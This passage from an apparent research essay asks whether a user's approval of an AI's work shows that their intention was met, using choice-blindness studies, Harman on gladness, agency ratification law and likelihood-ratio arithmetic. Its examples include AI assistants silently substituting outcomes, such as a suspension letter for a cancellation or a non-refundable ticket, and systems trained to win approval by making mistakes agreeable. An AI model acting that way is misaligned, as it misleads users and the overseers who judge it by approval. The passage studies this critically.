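When we judge an endorsement against a person's prior intention, we assume that they had one and that it deserves priority. Either assumption could be wrong. If the investor had no real view about suspension before reading the letter, they may have had no intention for it to contradict. And if they now prefer suspension, it seems odd to insist that they really want something else.

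### Preferences made while choosing

Research on decisions gives the first challenge some support. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. He quotes a joke about how three baseball umpires judge pitches. The first calls them as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches. Lichtenstein and Slovic present the same view in a 2006 book, also titled *The Construction of Preference*.

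Much of the evidence comes from bets. In a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 chance of 12 chips | 1 in 12 chance of 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 chance of 79 chips | 10 in 12 chance of 5 chips |

Each bet is worth nine chips on average, and people chose the two bets about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher 88 per cent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent priced the long shot higher.

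These people therefore seem to prefer one bet when asked to choose and the other when asked to name a price, probably because naming a price draws attention to the amount of money on offer. In a later study, such reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like a dinner for two instead of money. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by removing every flaw they could think of, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that people reviewing a letter rarely face.

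These results make it unlikely that people have a complete set of ready-made preferences, but they don't show that people have no preferences. The two bets were equally good on average, so a small shift of attention could decide between them. A bet that was worse in every respect would presumably have lost by either method.

The joke about the umpires also suggests a reply. Even on the third umpire's view, a pitch is a strike once he calls it one, and a scorekeeper who records something else has made a mistake. The investor, like the participants in the photograph experiment, may have decided on the spot, but still decided before the outcome arrived.

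Whether the assistant did what it was told depends on the investor's earlier choice, because that was the only one the assistant could follow. The choice the investor makes while reading the letter may be just as good a guide to what the investor should do next.

The challenge is stronger when people judge work they couldn't have specified in advance. Shankar and colleagues reported in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) that people settle their criteria for AI output while grading it. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the finding is about people. Ghafouri and colleagues argued in 2026 that raters of AI answers sometimes form their opinions on the spot. Even a careful person who works this way can't write a complete instruction, because they find out what matters to them by reading a draft. If they approve the draft, they are applying a standard it helped create, and a different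 draft might have led them to a different standard.

### Right about the present, wrong about the past

Some philosophers similarly defend the people in choice-blindness experiments. On the usual reading, which they call *choice error*, someone who explains why they picked a photograph they had actually rejected is mistaken about their choice. The philosophers argue that some cases may instead be *choice change*, in which the swap changes what the person prefers and they correctly report the new preference without realising it is new.

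One argument for choice change is that we should believe people's sincere reports unless we have a good reason not to. An earlier choice that conflicts with the report isn't a good reason, since people are allowed to change their minds. The other is that people's later choices tend to follow the option they were told they had chosen.

The evidence for this second argument is mixed. In the face experiments, many people went back to their original choice after a swap they had missed, so either their preference never changed or it changed back. Explaining the choice may itself create the new preference, in which case the preference didn't yet exist when the person started to explain.

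Whether we should believe a sincere report depends on what it is about. Someone holding the wrong photograph may like it now, but they are still mistaken if they say they chose it. In Yang's questionnaire, participants were asked what they finally intended, which is a question about the present, so those who answered "suspension" may not have made a mistake. The same answer would have been wrong if they had been asked what they told the assistant to write.

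On either reading, the approval does not reflect the person's prior intention. Which reading is correct matters more when deciding how to respond. If shown their original instruction, someone who is mistaken about their choice may correct themselves, while someone whose preference has changed may say they no longer want that.

### Being glad either way

Suppose the investor approves the suspension letter but would have approved a cancellation letter just as readily. We then can't infer from their approval which one they asked for. Such people were probably common in Yang's experiment, where 88 per cent of those given the cancellation letter and 75 per cent of those given the suspension letter sent it. If the two groups were alike, at least 63 per cent of people would have sent whichever letter they got.

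The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) discusses a similar problem in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. Harman is wondering whether to work on a paper or go to a movie, realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. This looks like good reasoning, but a fourteen-year-old could reason in the same way that she should have a baby now, because she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks the girl should wait, even though her prediction is correct and a mother can reasonably be glad that her child exists.

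Harman also discusses parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby because they expect to love the person the child becomes. Harman believes they should choose the implant, but acknowledges that this is controversial. The teenager's case supports the main point without relying on this claim.

Both the good and the bad reasoning seem to rely on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you can reasonably predict that you will reasonably prefer something later, and you won't be less informed or a worse judge by then, you should prefer it now. Harman rejects the principle because what it is reasonable to prefer can change even when nobody has learned anything. The mother's preference is reasonable because she loves her child, who doesn't exist yet when the girl is deciding.

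If the girl waits, she will probably love a later child and be glad she waited, so she would be glad either way. Harman thinks this reveals a flaw in the girl's reasoning, because the same reasoning would tell her both to have a baby now and not to. But it doesn't fully explain what has gone wrong, because the girl could still conclude that both options are reasonable, and Harman thinks that having a baby at fourteen is not. Comparing how glad she would be doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely support her family. She would be more intensely glad about a fifth child, once she had it, than about the sensible decision not to have one.

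Harman still thinks that being glad is usually some evidence that one did the right thing. For example, she will be glad she worked on the paper because that is the better choice. Gladness is not good evidence if it is unreasonable or rests on misleading information. The same is true if it comes from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

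The idea that evidence depends on its cause also applies when people approve an AI's work. Their approval is good evidence that the work matches the instruction if they approve because it matches. It is much weaker evidence if they approve because the work is well written, or because they have forgotten what they asked for.

The rest of the argument carries over less well. Harman asks what someone should do, while the investor's approval is meant to settle a factual question about what they wanted. People also don't love letters the way they love their children. And an investor who overlooks the substitution has been misled, so this is one of the easy cases that Harman sets aside.

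A closer parallel is an outcome that someone grows attached to. Suppose an AI system sends a job offer to the wrong applicant, who accepts. A year later, the manager knows about the mistake but values the new colleague and wouldn't undo it. That preference is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the system followed the manager's instruction.

### Permission after the fact

The manager's approval may still matter as permission, because someone can accept responsibility for a result without claiming to have asked for it. The law allows this through *ratification*, in which a principal adopts an agent's unauthorised act afterwards.

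Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential statement of US law, an agent's actual authority depends on the moment of acting. The agent must reasonably believe at that time, given what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. Deborah DeMott, in *Ratification*, explains that a principal who ratifies an unauthorised act is bound as if the agent had had this authority all along. (DeMott was the Restatement's Reporter, the scholar responsible for drafting it.)

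Ratification changes the legal effect of the act, but not what the principal had asked for. Principals usually need it only when the agent's authority was missing or unclear, so it is hardly a sign that the agent followed instructions. DeMott points out that the principal decides with hindsight. A client might ratify an unauthorised purchase because the price has since gone up, whatever they wanted at the time.

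Because ratification depends on consent, the principal generally has to know the material facts and consent to something specific. DeMott describes a client whose lawyer settled an injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that protects lawyers' clients, and the other driver's insurer argued that this ratified the settlement. In 2008 a Colorado court held that it did not clearly do so, because nothing in the client's paperwork had indicated that accepting the money would ratify the settlement.

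Principals who know that they are missing some of the facts and approve anyway are an exception. Judge Sandra Ikuta (2018), in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, takes an example from section 4.06 of the Restatement. If an agent buys a chandelier and the principal ratifies the purchase without inspecting it, knowing that it came from an old building, the principal takes the risk that it needs expensive rewiring.

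In the case itself, a marketing company knew that its contractor could advertise by text message, but not that the messages were illegal. The court held that the company had not ratified them, because ordinary text advertising wouldn't prompt a reasonable person to investigate. Judge Dorothy Nelson (2019), in *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc*, reached a different conclusion about a company that owned student loans. Its audits had found improper practices by debt collectors, but it didn't object when the same collectors stayed on, and it kept accepting the payments they brought in. Two of the three judges thought a jury could treat this as ratification. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification* instruction for juries sounds stricter, because it requires a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

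These rules apply to AI systems only by analogy, because the Restatement defines an agent as a person, but they still help in thinking about the investor who sends the suspension letter without noticing the change. An investor with no reason to be suspicious is like the marketing company, and hasn't really given permission for the substitution. A standing notice that AI makes mistakes probably doesn't change this, since it is much less specific than an audit that found actual problems. But the whole letter was on the screen, and someone who sends a letter without reading it knows they don't know what it says, so they are more like the buyer of the chandelier.

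Permission also doesn't always release the agent from the principal's claims. In US law, ratification normally does, but not if the principal ratified only to avoid a loss. DeMott gives the example of an agent who, without authority, lends the principal's money to someone who then becomes insolvent. The principal can try to recover the money in the bankruptcy proceedings and still hold the agent liable. Similarly, an investor might let a suspension letter stand because retracting it would be embarrassing, and still have a legitimate complaint about the assistant.

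### A settled request, a vague one and a change of mind

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a refundable ticket to Oslo for Friday morning. The agent books a non-refundable one, and the traveller glances at the confirmation and replies "perfect". The booking doesn't fulfil the intention they stated beforehand, however pleased they are with it. They haven't given permission for the change either, because they don't know about it. If they had noticed and decided that the lower price was worth the risk, the permission would be genuine, but the agent would still have booked the wrong ticket.

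The traveller also asks for "somewhere nice to stay", and the agent books a small hotel by the harbour. "Exactly what I wanted," the traveller says, although they had never thought about the harbour and might have said the same about a farmhouse in the hills. The remark doesn't accurately describe what they wanted beforehand, but nothing has gone wrong. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, the agent could book either place if it reasonably believed that the traveller would want it. The traveller's approval mostly settles a question that the request had left open.

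Even a vague request usually has unstated limits, though. If the hotel costs three times what the traveller would normally pay, the agent has probably missed something the traveller did want, and the traveller may not realise this until they see the bill.

Finally, the traveller asks for a hire car. The agent reserves a train ticket instead, explains that the roads are likely to be icy, shows what the car would have cost and offers to switch. The traveller compares the two and keeps the train. This is an informed change of mind, and it would be silly to hold them to their first request. The train fulfils their new intention, and they have given permission for it. But it isn't what they asked for, and a developer who counted their approval as evidence that the agent follows instructions would reward it for getting people to accept something else.

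The way the agent presents the options could also affect which one the traveller prefers. Slovic's research suggests that people may rank two options differently when they choose between them than when they put a value on each. A traveller who compares the car and the train might therefore reach a different decision from one who is only asked whether the train will do, and neither decision has to reflect a true preference. The advantage of comparing is that the traveller knows what they are giving up. The Restatement similarly requires disclosure from human agents who want permission for something that would otherwise be disloyal. They must disclose all material facts that they know, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, unless the principal already knows them or doesn't want to.

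## How much an endorsement says about whether the intention was met

A company that runs such a travel agent might see thousands of customers reply "perfect" without knowing what any of them wanted beforehand. How much those replies should raise its confidence in the agent depends on how often customers approve a booking that matches their prior intention, and how often they approve one that doesn't. The *likelihood ratio* divides the first rate by the second:

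LR = P(endorse | intention met) / P(endorse | intention missed).

Here P means probability and the vertical bar means "given that". If customers approve right and wrong bookings equally often, the ratio is 1 and an approval is no evidence that the booking was right. If they are three times as likely to approve a right booking as a wrong one, the ratio is 3.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

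odds after the endorsement = odds before it × LR.

The odds are the probability that the agent met the intention divided by the probability that it didn't. A probability of 50 per cent means odds of 1, so multiplying by a ratio of 3 gives odds of 3, or a probability of 75 per cent.

Customers who overlook the word "non-refundable" and customers who notice it but don't bother to complain both raise the second rate. The calculation works only if the customer wanted something definite beforehand, as with the refundable ticket but not the hotel by the harbour.

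### Ratios from the experiments

Swap experiments measure how often people endorse a miss. The first three rows of the table assume that everyone endorses a match. Yang measured both rates, because one group received the letter they had asked for. The last column shows how confident someone should be in a match after seeing an endorsement, if they had thought a match and a miss equally likely.

| | Endorsed a match | Endorsed a miss | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
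|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of AI answers (Wu) | 100% (assumed) | 91% | 1.10 | 52% |
| Faces on cards (Johansson and colleagues) | 100% (assumed) | 87% | 1.15 | 53% |
| Colour photographs (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*) | 100% (assumed) | 43.6% | 2.29 | 70% |
| Letters to a startup (Yang) | 88.3% | 75.0% | 1.18 | 54% |

Counting people gives the same answer for the last row. In Yang's two groups of 60, 53 people sent the cancellation letter they had asked for, and 45 sent a suspension letter they had not asked for. Someone who assumed that every letter sent carried out the sender's instruction would be right 53 times out of 98, or 54 per cent.

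With groups of this size, Yang's data fit any likelihood ratio from about 0.99 to 1.40, so sending the letter may have been no evidence that the intention was met. Wu estimates that people miss between 86 and 94 per cent of swaps, which gives a ratio between 1.06 and 1.16.

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for everyday AI use. The experimenters created every mismatch on purpose, and participants had little to lose by accepting one. Real mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than a swapped answer, and a competent assistant gets things right more than half the time.

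*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) provides some evidence from ordinary use. The study used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79 per cent of the conversations that went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. One common type was the "silent mismatch", in which the AI pursues a different goal from the user's but its answer is plausible enough that nobody remarks on it.

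If users never complained about a good answer, their silence would have a ratio of 1/0.79, or about 1.3. But silence is weaker evidence than endorsement, since many of these users asked one question and left. Among conversations in which the user wrote more than once, the share of failures that drew no complaint fell to 50 per cent, which would give a ratio of 2. The labels are also uncertain, because the model relied partly on signs such as a user's frustration. It may have missed failures that showed no such signs, and labelled some answers as failures even though the user was happy with them.

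### Asking a more specific question

The ratio depends heavily on what people have to do to endorse something. In the Tübingen photograph experiment, letting a picture pass without comment had a ratio of 2.29. Participants afterwards filled in a sheet to identify the swaps, and left 96.7 per cent of the unswapped pairs unmarked but only 15.6 per cent of the swapped ones. Leaving a pair unmarked therefore had a ratio of 0.967/0.156, or about 6.2, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 86 per cent.

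The same sheet was much less useful with grey faces. Participants left 91.3 per cent of the unswapped pairs and 56.5 per cent of the swapped ones unmarked, a ratio of only 1.6. Their silence during the experiment was better evidence, with a ratio of about 2.5. A specific question helps only if people can still answer it, and these participants had forgotten many of the swaps.

Asking for reasons can also help, if someone compares them with the record. In 21 per cent of Wu's swap trials, the rater's reason described the substituted answer, and in another 34.5 per cent it described the rater's original choice. Without a swap, both groups would presumably have described the recorded answer, so a reason that clearly fits that answer would have a ratio of 55.5/21, or about 2.6. A vague reason such as "Good response. I like it" probably has a ratio close to 1, because it fits either answer.

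Asking a second question, about what people intended, may also provide no further evidence that the intention was met. In Yang's substitution group, 34 people sent the suspension letter and then said they intended suspension. In the equally large group with the obedient assistant, only 34 people named cancellation, so at most 34 both sent the cancellation letter and agreed with it afterwards. The rate of sending a letter and then agreeing with it was therefore no higher with the obedient assistant than in the substitution group, a ratio of at most 1.

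People's confidence may be a better sign of whether their intention was met than a simple yes. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, had 119 students watch films of minor crimes and try to pick out each culprit from a set of photographs. Two days later, the students justified their decisions, but for two of the four culprits the researchers showed them a face they had not picked. Average confidence in those decisions fell from 69 to 44 out of 100, compared with 71 to 66 when the researchers had changed nothing.

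Some of that drop came from the 19 per cent of altered decisions that students objected to. But even if the objectors had started out about as confident as everyone else and their confidence had fallen to zero, the students who said nothing would still have lost about 15 points on average, roughly three times as much as after an unaltered decision. Confidence isn't always informative, though. In Yang's experiment, it did not differ detectably between people with the right letter and people with the wrong one.

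### Approvals and objections

An objection is usually much stronger evidence than an approval. In the Singapore experiment, Taya and colleagues found that people objected to 27 of 160 swapped faces and to none of the 160 chosen faces they had to explain. People were therefore 1/0.83, or 1.2, times as likely to approve a face they had chosen as a swapped one.

For an objection, we need the opposite ratio, P(object | intention missed) / P(object | intention met). The numerator is 17 per cent. People raised no false alarms in 160 trials, but they could still raise one in the next 160, so we shouldn't set the denominator to zero and treat an objection as conclusive. If the trials are independent, a false-alarm rate above 2 per cent is unlikely, so the ratio is probably at least 9. A ratio of 9 would raise the probability that the intention was missed from 50 to 90 per cent.

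An objection is stronger evidence than an approval because most people approve whatever they get, right or wrong, but seldom object without a reason. However, objections are rare. If half of all outcomes were wrong, people like Taya's participants would object to about one outcome in 12, and for the other 11 we would have only the weak evidence of an approval.

Objections lose their advantage when people also often object to correct outcomes. In the cursor experiment by Vogel and colleagues, people seldom rejected a face they wanted when the cursor went where they aimed it, so a rejection had a ratio of 14. When the cursor veered to the other side, they often rejected a face they wanted, and the ratio fell to 1.2. Similarly, a traveller who finds the agent slow or rude may complain about a correct booking.

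Encouraging people to speak up therefore has a cost. When students in the experiment by Marchant and colleagues heard bad gossip about the laboratory instead of good, the ratio for an approval rose from 1.08 to 1.21, but the ratio for an objection fell from 20 to 7. (There were so few false alarms that the last two figures are very rough.)

It also helps to know what someone is objecting to. In Yang's experiment, 15 of the 60 people offered the suspension letter didn't send it, but neither did seven of the 60 offered the correct letter. People were therefore only 2.1 times as likely not to send the letter when it was the wrong one. But seven of the 15 had asked for the letter to announce an exit, which is stronger evidence of a miss because the request would make little sense if the letter already did so.

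### Repeated approvals from one person

Multiplying the ratios of several approvals is correct only if someone who misses one error is no more likely than anyone else to miss the next. For four approvals with a ratio of 1.10 each, multiplying gives 1.10⁴, or 1.46.

Suppose a rater has approved all four of their recorded choices, and we want to know whether a software fault reversed all of them or none. If misses were independent, 69 per cent of Wu's raters (0.91⁴), or about 34 of the 50, would have missed all four swaps, but 39 did. Four approvals therefore give a likelihood ratio of 50/39, or 1.28, in favour of no reversal.

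A difference of five people could be due to chance, but experiments with more swaps per person show the same pattern more clearly.

| | Swaps per person | Expected to miss all, if independent | Missed all | Ratio if independent | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | 4 | 34 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Taya and colleagues | 5 | 13 of 32 | 20 of 32 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, photographs | 8 | 0.05 of 41 | 10 of 41 | 766 | 4.1 |

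In the photograph experiment, if eight approvals in a row (meaning that the person didn't object at the time) were independent of each other, they would raise the probability that the intention was met from 50 to 99.9 per cent. The actual likelihood ratio raises it only to 80 per cent. In the experiment with grey faces, the ratio for eight approvals was much higher because only one of the 23 participants never objected, but it is hardly reliable because it depends on that one person.

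Most of these ten people said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Someone who thinks that will approve every picture, so their eighth approval adds almost no evidence to their first. If a quarter of people approve everything, any number of approvals from one unknown person is at most four times as likely when their intentions were met as when they weren't. A customer who has approved 200 bookings in a row, for example, may be very satisfied or may never read the confirmations.

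An approval is stronger evidence that the intention was met when it comes from someone who has objected before. After their first objection, Taya's participants objected to 14 of the next 30 swaps, so an approval from one of them was about 1.9 times as likely when they had received their actual choice as when it had been swapped. For people who had not yet objected, the ratio was about 1.1.

Approvals from different people are more likely to be independent, but they can also share a cause. If five managers approve a report after reading the same misleading summary, their five approvals may be little better as evidence than one.

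### When approval becomes good evidence

The next table shows how much an approval should change someone's confidence that the intention was met, depending on their initial confidence and how many misses people approve. It again assumes that people approve every match.

| Misses that people approve | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 1.10 | 11% | 52% | 91% |
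| 43.6% | 2.29 | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| 20% | 5 | 36% | 83% | 98% |
| 5% | 20 | 69% | 95% | 99.4% |

The right-hand column may be the most realistic for simple requests. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old prompts to more recent models, the failure rate dropped from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent for the newer ones. At that rate, most approved answers would be right even if users approved nearly everything. But with Wu's ratio, an approval raises someone's confidence that an answer is right only from 90 to 91 per cent, so almost all of that confidence comes from the assistant's record.

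When an assistant often gets the intention wrong, most of the outputs people approve can still be wrong. In Yang's test with a founder who had decided to keep a company private, the models delivered 45 emails to the board, and only nine stated that decision. If founders approved such emails at the same rates as the investors approved their letters, about 23 per cent of the approved emails would state the founder's decision.

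Approval is much better evidence that the intention was met when a mismatch would be obvious. Sagana and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers took witnesses who had said the culprit wasn't among the photographs and presented them with a person they had supposedly identified. Between 12 and 18 per cent didn't notice, which gives acceptance a ratio between 5.6 and 8.3. When the researchers replaced one chosen face with another, 71 to 82 per cent didn't notice, and the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.4. Familiarity with the options may help too. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a study in which children choosing between chocolate brands they knew noticed about 85 per cent of the swaps, which gives a ratio of 6.7.

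Even an obvious miss is harder to catch after a delay. In the 2018 experiment, the witnesses waited two days, and their odds of catching a false identification were only 1.9 times their odds of catching a replaced face. That difference appeared only when the researchers included swaps that people reported later.

Careful checking has a similar effect. The 80 per cent detection rate in the interviews by Petitmengin and colleagues would give acceptance a ratio of 5. If the simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* had approved every success, seeing what had changed on the website would have raised the ratio for their approval from 1.8 to 3.7.

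As more people read carefully, approval becomes better evidence that the intention was met, but only slowly at first. Suppose some people check everything and the rest approve everything. If half are careful, approval is only twice as likely when the intention was met as when it wasn't. For it to be ten times as likely, nine out of ten must be careful. A company that persuades a few more customers to read their confirmations will therefore catch more errors, but it still can't conclude much from an approval.

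All these ratios would be lower if people also turned down some of the work that matched their intention. If they approve 80 per cent of matches and 91 per cent of misses, the ratio is 0.88, and an approval is slight evidence that the work missed the intention. This could happen if the misses are more pleasant to read than the matches. A high satisfaction score from the lay raters in *GAUGE* had a ratio of 0.99, although those raters hadn't assigned the work. Training a system to win approval could lower the ratio by making its mistakes more agreeable. This seems plausible because Naveed and Fain found that people were less satisfied with the assistant told to put accuracy first.

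The evidence needs to be stronger when more is at stake. For one approval to raise our confidence that a booking matches the request from 90 to 99 per cent, approval must be 11 times as likely for a match as for a miss. Even if people approve every match, they must then catch at least 91 per cent of the misses, whereas Wu's raters caught 9 per cent. A company that keeps its customers' instructions can more easily compare a sample of the approved bookings with the original requests and count how many match.
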